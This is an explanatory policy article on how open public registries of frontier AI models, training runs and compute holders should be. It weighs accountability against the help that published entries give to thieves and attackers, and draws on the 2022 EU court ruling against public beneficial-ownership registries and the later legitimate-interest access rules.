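# How public AI model and compute registries should be when disclosure also helps attackers

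## What AI registries would record and who might misuse them

An AI registry is an official list in which companies must record the AI models they build, the computing work that produced those models, or the hardware they own. Governments already keep such lists for medicines, chemicals, nuclear material and companies. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes registration as often the first step towards legal action, because a court or regulator must know that a company exists and who answers for it before it can deal with that company. Company registries meet that need by making each firm name an agent who can receive court papers.

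Each field in a registry entry holds one item of information, such as a name, an address or an amount of computing power. Public entries let outsiders check on the companies and the regulator, but thieves, saboteurs and hostile states can read them too. Lawmakers faced the same conflict over registries of company owners, which the EU opened to everyone until its highest court ruled against that in 2022. Governments are still deciding who may read which parts of AI registries.

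### Frontier models, compute and model weights

Most of the registries at issue concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model in wide use for at least twelve months, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model*. Legislators would struggle to enforce a definition like that because companies could dispute which tests count, so lawmakers have turned to measurable criteria.

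A model learns during a training run. Computers feed it large amounts of text, images or other data, measure how far its output is from what it should have been, and slightly adjust the numbers inside it to shrink the error. They repeat this process, often for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The run's compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed. Compute also means computing power in general, which for a data centre is the number of chips or the hours they run.

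Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and place it in a class that carries extra duties. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California does so in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), better known as the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states count later rounds of training toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

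A registry would be much longer under the European threshold of 10^25 operations than under the American one of 10^26. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, a count that Rijo dates to June 2025. Far fewer are above 10^26. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the European threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, and the AI Act requires the Commission to change it when necessary.

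Training an AI model produces its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying for the training. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, cost "a few $10M's", according to its developer's chief executive. Some developers publish their weights, which leaves nothing to steal. Others guard their weights more closely than any other asset, and much of the worry about registries is that an entry might reveal where the weights are and how well the developer protects them.

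### Three kinds of registry

The most familiar kind of AI registry lists models and their developers. It typically records the developer's name, address and owners, the model's name and release date, its size, its intended uses, the results of safety tests, and whether the weights are public. A 2024 proposal for such a registry by McKernon and colleagues would also have developers describe their security standards and how they monitor a model after release. New York's lawmakers chose a much shorter filing, which covers the company, its offices, its larger owners and three people officials can contact.

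A registry of training runs might record each run's number of operations, start and end dates, energy consumption and hardware. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, a copy of an AI Act technical annex, lists several of these details, along with the model's architecture and the origin of its training data. European regulators can demand this information, but the public does not see it. Developers can have to file before a model exists. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, went further and covered planned training, its physical and digital security, and the ownership of the resulting weights.

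A registry of compute holders would list the organisations that own or operate large numbers of AI chips, along with the address of each data centre, the number and type of chips, the electrical capacity and perhaps the main customers. Epoch AI already publishes an unofficial version, which relies on satellite images and permit records rather than mandatory filings to estimate the power, location and construction timeline of AI data centres. It estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Since the largest holders are already known, an official list would only add details of particular sites and information about smaller holders.

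The three kinds of registry overlap, but officials might want more than one because each would record something different. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Amazon and the developer Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training, so the whole site could in theory perform 7 × 10^20 a second and pass 10^26 in about 40 hours. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so several days is a more realistic estimate. A list of compute holders would show officials who could cross the 10^26 line that quickly, filings on training runs would show who had done it, and a list of models would show which models resulted.

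### Four ways to give access to the same entry

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and files a registry entry with five fields: the names of the company and the model, the compute used, a summary of the safety tests, the address of the data centre that holds the weights, and the name and phone number of an employee who answers officials' questions.

With open access, anyone can read all five fields without giving a reason, so the registry's staff can't tell whether a reporter or a thief looked up Larkfield.

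Under legitimate-interest access, a reader must belong to a recognised group, such as journalists or university researchers, or show a reason that the law accepts. The registry would probably admit a researcher comparing safety tests across companies, and would refuse a person who declined to explain the request. Its staff have to judge applications, and a false one may still succeed.

Under government-only access, only authorised officials can read the entry, and others may not even know that Larkfield filed one. This keeps the address and telephone number from most attackers, although a breach of the government's computers would expose every entry at once. It also means nobody outside government can notice when an official overlooks a missing test.

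Tiered access sets who can see each field. The public might see the names, the compute figure and the test summary, while only officials see the address and the contact details. Approved researchers could form a middle tier with access to the full test results.

The EU already requires tiered disclosure for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers keep technical documentation for the regulator, give different documents to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. The EU's planned database of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that depends on what a system does and has no compute threshold, is also tiered. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, most entries will be public, but records of real-world tests stay with the authorities unless the developer agrees to publish them. Entries from policing,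 migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section, according to the recital reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 71*.

### Who might misuse an entry

People who steal model weights want a working copy to use, sell or strip of its safeguards. Of Larkfield's five fields, the location of the weights would interest them most. A fuller entry would also describe the company's defences, which would be just as useful to them. Regulators ask for this information because theft could do so much damage. In California, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury.

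Chip thieves and smugglers would look in a registry of compute holders for chip types, quantities and addresses. The best AI chips are expensive, and export controls keep them from some countries, so there is a market for stolen or diverted ones. A list of models would be of no use to these people, because they want the hardware.

Saboteurs and hostile states want to stop the machines from working. Strikes hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain (Euronews, 2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, rates it highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati sites deliberately. The Iranian news agency Tasnim afterwards published a list of American technology sites as targets, and Euronews found that most of them had a role in AI or cloud computing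 for the region. In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its Emirati zones, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

Other attackers target individuals. They may want to frighten an executive, punish an owner or pressure an employee with access to something valuable, which requires a name and a way to reach the person. Company names can be enough for a cruder threat. Iran's Revolutionary Guards listed 18 companies as targets and warned their employees to leave their workplaces, according to TechCentral.ie's *Iran threatens cyberattacks on 18 American tech giants*. AI registries collect personal details because officials need someone to contact. The EU's database will hold the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering a system. New York's office will publish its list of developers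 without their contacts.

Commercial rivals also have reasons to read entries closely. A competitor who learns a model's architecture or the source of its training data saves time and money, and the developer loses an advantage, but nobody's safety necessarily suffers. The law has long handled such trade-secret problems separately from security. The two can overlap, since McKernon and colleagues point out that details of training techniques could also help a careless or ill-equipped developer build a dangerous model. Even so, a company that dislikes disclosure has an incentive to present a commercial objection as a security one. California and New York let developers redact parts of their published safety documents on either ground, but require them to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as the underlying concern allows.

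### Who uses entries to hold companies to account

Regulators are the first readers of any registry. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators of frontier AI have limited expertise and limited access to information. Mandatory filings directly address the lack of information. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office has been receiving information from developers since August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce developers' duties a year later. Officials can collect this information and enforce these duties with a closed registry.

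Journalists need registry entries to be published, or at least a right to apply for access to them. They can compare an entry with what a company has told its customers or investors, and trace ownership from one firm to another. They may also discover that a regulator has failed to act on a filing.

The benefit of a registry is easiest to measure for researchers, because they already try to work without one. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. When it checked this method against models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so an error of that size in either direction would put the true figure at about 0.7 × 10^25 or 3.5 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the European threshold. Epoch AI lists 22 more models that it believes fall below the threshold,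 though it cannot rule out that they exceed it. A public registry that recorded each model's compute would settle these cases.

Customers want assurance about what they are buying. McKernon and colleagues propose that business users verify that a model is registered, so unregistered developers would lose sales. This check might require only the model's name and confirmation that a valid entry exists.

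People who live near a planned data centre may want to know how much electricity and water it will use, when construction will end and who will run it. They do not need to know how many chips are inside, let alone which customers' models run there.

Other governments might use entries to respond to a cross-border accident or to check a rival country's claims about its industry. McKernon and colleagues compare this to how national registries of nuclear material support nonproliferation efforts. Publication is an awkward way to serve these governments, because allies can get the information privately and hostile states are potential attackers.

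### The question to ask of each field

The question for each field in each registry is what publishing it would add for each of these groups. The accountability gain is the wrongdoing or error that outsiders can find or deter because they can read the field. The added help to attackers is what they can learn from it. Both count only what publication adds to the information already available. Evidence on whether public lists have helped attackers in practice bears on the second.

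Publishing Larkfield's telephone contact would help someone who wants to harass the employee and would hardly help a researcher. Publishing the compute figure would settle whether the law applies to the model and would be of little use to a chip thief or a saboteur. The address is harder to judge. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that on 3 April 2026 an Iranian general published a video that threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi and showed it in satellite imagery. A site that size can be found without a registry. But if a small, unmarked building holds a copy of the weights, its published address could be the one thing an attacker lacked.

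## Public ownership registries in the EU and the 2022 court ruling

The EU court's 2022 ruling concerned registries of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, even if other names appear on paper. The case began when a businessman and a company in Luxembourg objected to public access.

### How a shell company hides its owner

The law treats a company as a person that can hold a bank account, buy a house and own other companies, so a company's legal owner may be another company. The FACTI Panel, a United Nations panel on financial integrity, gives the example of an ownership chain in which company A belongs to company B, B belongs to C, and C belongs to a woman called Mary. B is A's legal owner because it holds the shares, and Mary is A's beneficial owner because she is the person at the end of the chain.

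Suppose Mary is a government minister who has taken a bribe and wants to buy a house with it. Company A buys the house for her. It is a shell company with no staff or trade, only a bank account and the house. A reporter who looks up the house in the land registry finds A's name. Company records in A's home country show that company B holds A's shares, and records in a second country show that company C holds B's. C's country does not publish the names of shareholders, so the reporter's search stops there. The police can continue, but they have to ask a foreign government for help, and Mary may have sold the house by the time it replies.

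She can add another layer by putting C's shares in her driver's name and telling him how to vote. The Engine Room, a data and technology nonprofit, calls such stand-ins "straw persons" and warns that using them can make it almost impossible for even public authorities to identify an owner. People have used these arrangements to evade tax, launder money and finance terrorism. The Panama Papers, files leaked from a law firm in 2016, showed how common they were.

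With a registry of beneficial owners, the reporter needs only one search. Company A has to find out who is at the end of the chain and file Mary's name in its own country. The driver's involvement makes no legal difference, because the EU definition covers people who control a company as well as people who own it. If a company has tried everything and still cannot identify an owner, and has no grounds for suspicion, it files the name of a senior manager instead.

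A supplies the information itself, which is an obvious weakness. A company that exists to hide Mary will probably file the driver's name, and registry staff who process thousands of entries may not notice. Someone who knows the driver might notice, because they would know he could never have paid for the house. Supporters of open access have this kind of accountability in mind, and it requires that people outside government can read the entry.

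In 2013 G8 leaders agreed that authorities should have information on beneficial owners and that the public should see some of it. Several countries then set up registries, starting with Britain in 2016. The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, and more than 200 jurisdictions follow them, according to the anti-corruption research centre U4.

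### From legitimate interest to open access

The EU's first rules on ownership registries came in Directive 2015/849, the fourth anti-money-laundering directive, which took effect in June 2017. Each member state had to keep a central registry that public authorities could read without restriction. Banks and other businesses legally required to check their customers could consult it for that purpose. Any other person or organisation had to show a legitimate interest, and could then see at least the owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and extent of the owner's stake. Member states could make an exception if access would expose an owner to fraud, kidnapping, blackmail, violence or intimidation. The directive contained no uniform definition of a legitimate interest, so member states adopted different ones.

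Directive 2018/843 opened the registries to "any member of the general public" and kept the minimum list of fields. It allowed states to publish more, including "at least the date of birth or contact details". States could also make readers register online and pay a fee to cover administrative costs. They could still exempt owners at risk in exceptional circumstances, after a detailed assessment of each case.

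Access to registries of trusts remained limited to people with a legitimate interest. Zigo (2023), in the Bratislava Law Review article *CJEU*, connects this limit with a 2016 decision by France's Constitutional Court that a public registry of trusts infringed the right to private life. EU lawmakers therefore had an early warning that open access might not survive in court.

EU lawmakers gave their reasons for opening the company registries in the directive's preamble, which the Court of Justice of the European Union reprinted in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022). Public access would let journalists and civil society organisations scrutinise the entries. Owners would have to consider their reputations, because anyone about to sign a contract with a company would know who was behind it. Investigators, including those outside the EU, would get information faster. Lawmakers hoped that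 transparency would deter money laundering. They expected investors to gain confidence in the markets, but called this a side effect and not the purpose. They also wrote that the public data should be limited and clearly defined, and should cover only owners' business activities.

The EU also had a practical reason to drop the "legitimate interest" test. The European Commission's impact assessment had found that the lack of a uniform definition of the term was causing difficulties, and dropping the test removed the need to define it.

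### Two complaints about the Luxembourg registry

Luxembourg created its registry by a law of 13 January 2019 and put Luxembourg Business Registers in charge of it. Companies had to file thirteen fields about each beneficial owner. Anyone could read ten of them online: surname, first names, nationality, day, month and year of birth, place of birth, country of residence, and the nature and extent of the stake. The owner's address and identification numbers were not public. Luxembourg went beyond the EU minimum by publishing the day and place of birth, which help readers distinguish people with the same name but also help anyone trying to impersonate an owner.

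An owner or company could ask the registry to let only national authorities, financial institutions, bailiffs and notaries see an entry. The registry hid the entry from the public as soon as it received the request and kept it hidden until any appeal was over.

According to *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (Pitruzzella, 2022), the first applicant, identified only as WM, was the beneficial owner of 35 commercial companies and a property company called YO. All of them asked for the exemption, and the registry refused. WM told the Luxembourg District Court that his work often took him to politically unstable countries with a lot of crime, where he risked kidnapping, violence and even death. He argued that the risk would grow if ill-intentioned people could learn that he was the beneficial owner of one of the companies, because they would assume that it belonged to him.

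The registry answered that WM's role in these companies was common knowledge, because the press had reported it many times and anyone could find it with a simple internet search. On that view, a kidnapper would learn nothing new from the entry. The District Court asked the EU court whether an owner loses protection when the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

Sovim, a Luxembourg company, argued more broadly that publishing its owner's identity and personal data violated the right to privacy whether or not anyone was in danger, and that nobody had shown how unchecked public access would help against money laundering. As a fallback, it argued that its owner and his family, who travelled or lived in Africa, might be kidnapped. The District Court asked the EU court whether open access was valid at all. It also asked whether data protection law allowed a registry to show personal data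 to an unlimited number of people without letting the owner learn who had looked.

One law firm representing owners writes in Mondaq's *CJEU invalidates the public access to UBO registers* that it asked the District Court to refer the questions to the CJEU, and that the court agreed in one of the firm's cases and put the others on hold.

### The Advocate General's opinion

Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella gave his opinion on 20 January 2022. An Advocate General is a member of the court, but not one of its judges, who proposes an answer in important cases that the judges may reject. Pitruzzella began with the principle that governments should act in the open while private people may keep their affairs private. He thought this boundary had blurred because some private conduct affects the fundamental interests of the community, and the law can then require openness from private people too.

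Pitruzzella considered the harm to owners moderate. According to Zigo, he reasoned that the mandatory fields were few and not particularly sensitive, and that they did not directly expose anyone's intimate life. A summary in Chambers' *Public access to beneficial owner information validated by the Advocate General* reports that he also thought open access, without any test of legitimate interest, was necessary to fight money laundering.

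Pitruzzella proposed deleting the words "at least" from the directive because they let member states add fields, and he regarded disclosing precise contact details, such as a home address, as a serious intrusion. He also wanted states to know who was reading the registry and to tell the owner when this was necessary to protect the owner's rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Prévention du blanchiment de capitaux et protection de la vie privée* (2022), a press release on the opinion, explains that his proposal would make exemptions compulsory for people at disproportionate risk.

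The press release on the Advocate General's opinion announced that he had confirmed the validity of open access, while Wahl (2022), in *AG Opinion on Public Access to Information on Beneficial Owners*, reported that he had found the directive partly invalid. Both accounts were correct, because he would have kept open access but limited it to a fixed set of fields, required readers to be identifiable, and ensured that exemptions worked.

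Privacy lawyers disagreed with the Advocate General's view that the data was not very sensitive. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya was among the sceptics in *Conflicting AG opinion highlights the privacy issues with public information registers* (2022), and one of its partners, Filippo Noseda, represents clients on this issue. The judges' ruling was closer to these lawyers' view than to the Advocate General's.

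### How the court reasoned

A Grand Chamber of fifteen judges ruled on 22 November 2022. It applied Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life, and Article 8, which protects personal data. A law may limit these rights if it leaves their essence intact, serves a recognised public aim and is proportionate. A proportionate law is suitable for its aim, goes no further than strictly necessary, and strikes a fair balance between the aim and the rights.

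In the full text, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (grande chambre)* (2022), the judges first considered whether open access interferes with these rights. They found that it does, because the entries contain information about identified people, even if that information concerns their business activities. Under the court's earlier case law, passing personal data to third parties is an interference even if the data is not sensitive and the person has suffered no inconvenience. WM and Sovim therefore did not have to prove that anyone was in danger, and the court recorded the applicants' fears without testing them. As a result, the judgment provides very little evidence about whether public registries lead to kidnappings.

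The judges then explained why the interference was serious. A reader can combine the entries into a profile of someone's wealth and of the industries, countries and companies in which that person has invested. Because the entries are online, a potentially unlimited number of people can easily read them, including some who are curious about a person's finances for reasons unconnected with money laundering.

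Copying makes the harm worse. Once the data is public, people can keep it and pass it on, and each further copy makes it harder, or even impossible, for the owner to fight abuse. A state that later grants an exemption or closes its registry cannot recall copies that strangers already hold. This part of the reasoning applies to publication in general, not only to company ownership.

The judges agreed with the lawmakers that preventing money laundering and terrorist financing can justify even a serious interference with fundamental rights. But they rejected a second justification from the Council, which represents the member states' governments and had relied on the principle of transparency in the EU treaties. The judges replied that this principle concerns public institutions and public money, and that the identity of private owners has no such link to government.

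The court accepted that open access was suitable for the aim, since greater transparency makes it harder to use companies for money laundering. The rule failed at the next stage, strict necessity, which requires that no less intrusive measure could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. The obvious alternative was the older legitimate-interest test.

At the hearing, the judges asked the Commission whether it had considered writing a uniform definition of legitimate interest. The Commission said it had, but had given up because the concept was hard to define in law, even a definition would be difficult to apply, and officials might make arbitrary decisions. The judges held that the difficulty of saying exactly who should have access does not justify giving it to everyone.

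The judges also rejected the lawmakers' reasons for open access. The preamble had justified it by the scrutiny that the press and civil society would provide. The judges answered that journalists already have a legitimate interest in the information, as do civil society organisations connected with the fight against money laundering, people who may do business with a company and want to know its owner, and financial institutions and authorities that don't already have access. Lawmakers had also written that public access "can contribute" to fighting the misuse of companies and "would also help" investigations. The judges found this wording too modest to show that public access was strictly necessary.

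The judges compared owners' rights under the two systems with some care, but they largely assumed that a journalist with a legitimate interest would get the data in practice. That assumption is the easiest part of the ruling to attack, and the Commission's warning about arbitrary decisions applies directly to it. If the officials who judge applications are slow or hostile, legitimate-interest access may intrude less on owners but also catch fewer launderers, in which case it is not an equally effective alternative.

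In the final balancing, the judges also agreed with Pitruzzella that the words "at least" left it too vague which fields were public. They held that fighting money laundering is primarily the responsibility of public authorities and of businesses with specific legal duties, such as banks, which the directive already gave access. They found that open access interfered with rights considerably more than the 2015 system did, and that any extra benefit against money laundering did not make up for the difference. The judgment contains no figures on investigations or convictions under either system, so this comparison was a legal assessment rather than an empirical one.

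The EU institutions had pointed to two safeguards. States could require readers to register, and they could exempt owners at risk of kidnapping, extortion or harassment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's English press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the judges found that these optional provisions neither showed a proper balance nor gave owners sufficient protection against abuse. Zigo notes that before the ruling, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Austria required readers to register, while Denmark, Romania and Slovakia did not.

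Exemptions are also hard to get. In Germany an owner has to prove the danger in detail, usually with a full security analysis covering family, finances and how well known the person already is, according to *Transparency obligations and public registers* by the law firm Oppenhoff. Exemptions don't help owners who can't afford this or who don't realise the danger until later. Pitruzzella would have fixed the exemptions and kept open access, but the judges considered them too weak to justify keeping it.

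### What the court left standing

The judges struck out only the 2018 amendment that required member states to give the public access in all cases. Companies must still identify their beneficial owners and file the information in a central registry. As Pitruzzella had pointed out, nobody in the case had challenged those duties. Authorities keep unrestricted access, and banks can still check their customers. Registries of trusts already used the legitimate-interest test and were not in dispute.

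The ruling also left ordinary company registries in place. The Commission had relied on *Manni*, an earlier case about rules that require companies to publish details of their legal representatives. The judges rejected the comparison because those rules had a different purpose and covered different personal data. A state can therefore still publish who is authorised to sign for a company, even if it no longer shows the public who ultimately owns the company.

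The highest EU court recognised that journalists and civil society organisations that work against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. It did not say how they should prove who they are, whether they could search the whole registry, or how quickly officials must answer them.

The judges did not decide WM's case. They saw no need to answer the questions about exemptions, which assumed that open access was valid. So there is no EU answer on whether someone loses protection when the information is already easy to find, although how easy it is to find determines how much a registry adds to what a kidnapper could learn elsewhere. German practice gives a partial answer. Oppenhoff writes that an owner generally has no protectable interest in hiding data that another public registry already shows. The judges also left open whether owners may find out who has looked them up.

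### The immediate reactions

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registries to the public the day after the ruling. This shut out the journalists whose interest the court had just recognised, at least until each state set up a way to readmit them. The European Federation of Journalists protested in *EU Court of Justice decision to “invalidate” transparency in beneficial ownership* that reporters had lost access to the Luxembourg registry, which had made possible OpenLux, an investigation into the country's companies. Defenders of the ruling can reply that it entitles reporters to request access, but this is of little use while a registry has no procedure for granting it.

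Tax Justice Network's *Privacy Washing and Beneficial Ownership Transparency* (2024) extends the objection beyond the first weeks. The group, which campaigns against financial secrecy, argues that a legitimate-interest test makes the registries ineffective, adds work for overstretched staff, and forces people without direct access to spend most of their time obtaining information instead of using it. Supporters of the ruling accept that access will be less convenient but answer, in Zigo's account, that the people who matter can still do their work and that owners keep their rights. He also reports a suggestion that an EU digital identity could give registered journalists and investigators automatic access. This would address much of the complaint about delay, but only for people whom a state agrees to recognise.

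Investigators also worry about having to name a target in advance. *Data protection and privacy in beneficial ownership disclosure*, published by Open Ownership, a group that promotes ownership transparency, says that nobody can predict which of the thousands of companies and trusts will matter, and that finding financial crime may require searching all of them. The court's reasoning does not rule out such searches, because a state could give a recognised journalist access to the entire registry. But the judgment also does not forbid a state from demanding a separate justification for each company, which would make such searches impossible.

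Critics doubted the kidnapping argument long before the ruling. Open Government Partnership's *Germany*, a post written before Germany opened its registry, argues that a criminal looking for a victim would have to choose perhaps thirty companies, look up their owners, and then do the hard work of finding out where each one lives and when they leave the house. There are easier ways to pick a victim, and shareholder records would often give the same names. This is persuasive about a criminal who starts with nothing, but less so for WM's situation, in which a gang has already identified a foreign visitor and his company and only needs to know whether he is the owner. The ruling does not rest on the danger, so disproving it would not have preserved open access.

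Another argument against the 2022 ruling relies on *Halet v Luxembourg*, in which the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, had recently stressed the importance of public debate about tax avoidance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Public Beneficial Ownership* concludes that lawmakers should give "public watchdogs" a full right of access to the data. This would stop officials from turning away journalists and campaigners case by case. It would not restore access for everyone, so it fits with the 2022 ruling more easily than the proposal's tone suggests.

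Lawyers writing in Inside Privacy's *CJEU invalidates public anti-money laundering registers on privacy grounds* took the judgment to mean that the court will carefully scrutinise any sharing of personal data with third parties. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* conceded that the debate needed "more nuanced solutions" than it had produced so far. The group also noted that the judgment has no legal implications for countries outside the EU.

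Member states responded to the ruling differently. France kept its registry open, and on 19 January 2023 the economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, said it would stay open until the government had worked out what the ruling required. Mondaq's *The general public's access to data recorded in the register* reports that the announcement already mentioned that media and civil society bodies with a legitimate interest could continue to use it. EU lawmakers, who were already negotiating new anti-money-laundering laws, now had to define "legitimate interest", although the Commission had told the judges it could not produce a workable definition.

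## Access for people with a legitimate interest

The EU's sixth anti-money-laundering directive, Directive (EU) 2024/1640 of May 2024, lists who has a "legitimate interest" instead of defining the term. Journalists, campaigners and several other groups now qualify in advance, and anyone else can try to persuade registry staff that they qualify too. The directive also sets which fields each reader can see and how long staff have to answer, which leaves national officials less discretion.

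### Who qualifies and what they see

Under the European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024), Article 12 of the directive, ten groups automatically have a legitimate interest. Journalists and civil society organisations, including academics, qualify if their work concerns money laundering, terrorist financing or "predicate offences", the crimes, such as corruption, that produce the money being laundered. People about to do business with a company qualify if they want to prevent money laundering in the deal. Foreign investigators and regulated foreign businesses, such as banks, qualify when they need the data for their own checks. The other groups are officials who register companies or hand out EU funds and public contracts, and firms that sell screening products to banks. Registry staff decide all other requests case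 by case.

Applicants must prove their job or function. Most must also show a connection with the company they are asking about, but journalists and civil society organisations do not have to. Lawmakers explained in the directive's preamble, published by the Council of the EU, that they wanted to protect these people from retaliation. They added that staff should not consider a journalist's outlet or previous experience, so a blogger can qualify.

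Every approved reader is entitled to the basic information that the 2018 directive required states to make public, from the owner's name to the size of the stake. Journalists, civil society organisations and foreign investigators are also entitled to the names of past owners and a description of the ownership structure, even for companies that closed in the previous five years.

The rules take effect in stages. Abbott Pugh (2026), who tracks ownership registries for the website OpenCheck, reports in *Two months on* that member states had until 10 July 2025 to create some legal route to access for people with a legitimate interest. Detailed rules on who gets access, by what procedure and with what exceptions were due on 10 July 2026. Since 10 November 2026, registry staff have had to answer a first application within 12 working days. Most of the rest of the directive is due on 10 July 2027.

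### One application, step by step

Suppose the reporter who could not trace the owner of the minister's house tries again, and Company A now files its ownership in an EU country that has put the whole directive into national law. The European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024), Article 13 of the directive, sets out what happens next.

The reporter has to prove her identity and occupation, but she does not have to mention company A or the minister, Mary. The directive does not specify which documents prove that someone is a journalist, but the European Union's *Templates and procedures* (2024) requires the Commission to issue standard forms.

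Staff must answer an application within 12 working days. They get seven more working days if they ask for more documents. During a sudden rush of applications, they can also add 12 working days, and then another 12. An applicant could wait up to 43 working days, which is more than eight weeks.

Staff may refuse an applicant only on listed grounds, for example because she has not shown a legitimate interest or because they have "a reasonable concern" that she will use the data for something else. They must give reasons, and she can challenge the decision.

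If staff approve, she receives a certificate that lasts three years. They can recheck her occupation after 12 months, and she must report a change of job. She then asks about company A and gets Mary's basic details, a description of the chain through companies B and C, and the earlier owners. If Mary put the shares in her driver's name last year, the history should show the switch, provided the company filed honestly and on time. That may be the most useful part of the entry. From July 2027 companies must report changes within 28 days, according to Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026), so even an honest entry may be about a month out of date.

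Staff have seven working days to answer each later request. A requester may find that one company leads to a second, and the second to a third. If staff handled each lookup separately and took the full seven days, five lookups in a row would take 35 working days, or seven weeks.

The registry records the search, but nobody tells company A about it. Mary can ask under data protection law who has looked at her data, and staff will tell her that a journalist did, but not which one. The directive settles whether owners may find out who has looked them up, which the EU court had left open. The answer still alerts Mary to the journalist's interest, and if only one reporter has been asking about her house, she can probably guess the name. If the search was made by a possible business partner, the owner can learn exactly who it was. Foreign investigators can ask staff to hide their searches for up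 to five years, and then for a further year at a time.

If the reporter's investigation leads to another EU country, she can use her certificate there to prove her occupation, but staff will still check her identity.

### What happened when people applied

In 2025, Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, applied for access to beneficial ownership registers in the 14 EU countries that already had a legitimate-interest procedure. Its *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes how staff applied on the group's behalf, sending identity documents, proof of employment, the group's founding papers and an explanation of its work against money laundering. Belgium, Finland, Ireland and Malta took applications by email. The other countries used online portals, most of which required a national or EU electronic identity.

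| Country | Fee per extract | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | None | Immediate access with an electronic identity |
| Belgium | None | Answer in under a week |
| France | None | Access after about 20 days |
| Austria | €4 | Access after about 20 days |
| Spain | None yet | Login failed; the group's Spanish branch got access after about six months |
| Germany | €1.65 plus VAT | No answer after six months |
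| Hungary | About €3.80 | Refusal after four months |
| Ireland | None | Refusal on the same day |

Only Ireland and Hungary refused access outright. Irish officials wanted evidence that the company had links to a convicted person or held assets in a high-risk country. No other country in the test imposed such conditions, according to Transparency International Ireland's *TI tested access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries* (2025). Hungarian officials asked the group to prove legal, ownership, business or family ties to the company, although Hungarian law lists those ties only as examples.

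In Lithuania, the testers needed machine translation to complete two forms, and a further step involved a document with more than 20 questions. Spanish officials accepted applications only in Spanish. France's entries left out the owner's citizenship, and Spain's left out the size of the stake. No country supplied historical data.

Transparency International campaigned for open registries and helped to shape the 2024 directive, so it is not neutral, but the refusals and waiting times are documented. The test covered one well-known organisation with staff to handle the paperwork, and a freelance journalist would probably have done worse. French officials accepted an employment contract as proof of affiliation, and Austrian officials asked for one, which a freelancer may not have. The test also predated the deadline for the detailed rules, so it measured the older national procedures.

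Legal access appears to have spread faster than practical access. Kyckr's later report, *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU*, finds that 24 of the 27 member states have made legitimate-interest access lawful, but only 44.4% of the registries, which would be 12 of 27, are open in practice to journalists, researchers and regulated businesses from outside the EU. Kyckr sells business data as an alternative to using the registries directly, so it benefits when access looks difficult.

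Some people have challenged refusals of access. In *Alleged lack of legitimate interest to access Register of Beneficial Owners* (2026), Malta's Ombudsman describes a complaint against the country's business registry, which had restricted access to only authorities and regulated businesses after the 2022 ruling.

### National laws in late 2026

Most member states have missed at least one of the deadlines. In September 2025 the Commission opened proceedings against 11 states over the first deadline, according to a notice reproduced by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York. On 25 September 2026 it sent formal letters to 18 states over the detailed access rules. Seven states were in both groups: Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Germany, Greece and Poland.

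The letters are an imperfect guide to where people can get access. As Abbott Pugh points out, a state can receive one for not notifying the Commission of its laws, and France and Luxembourg are on the 2026 list although both already run some form of legitimate-interest access. His survey of the 18 states two months later is more informative. Only Austria had brought new access rules into force, on 5 November, with answers in 12 working days and decisions valid across the EU. Greece had passed a law but had not yet opened access. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had finished a consultation, and Estonia had changed its plans. He found no new step in the other eleven.

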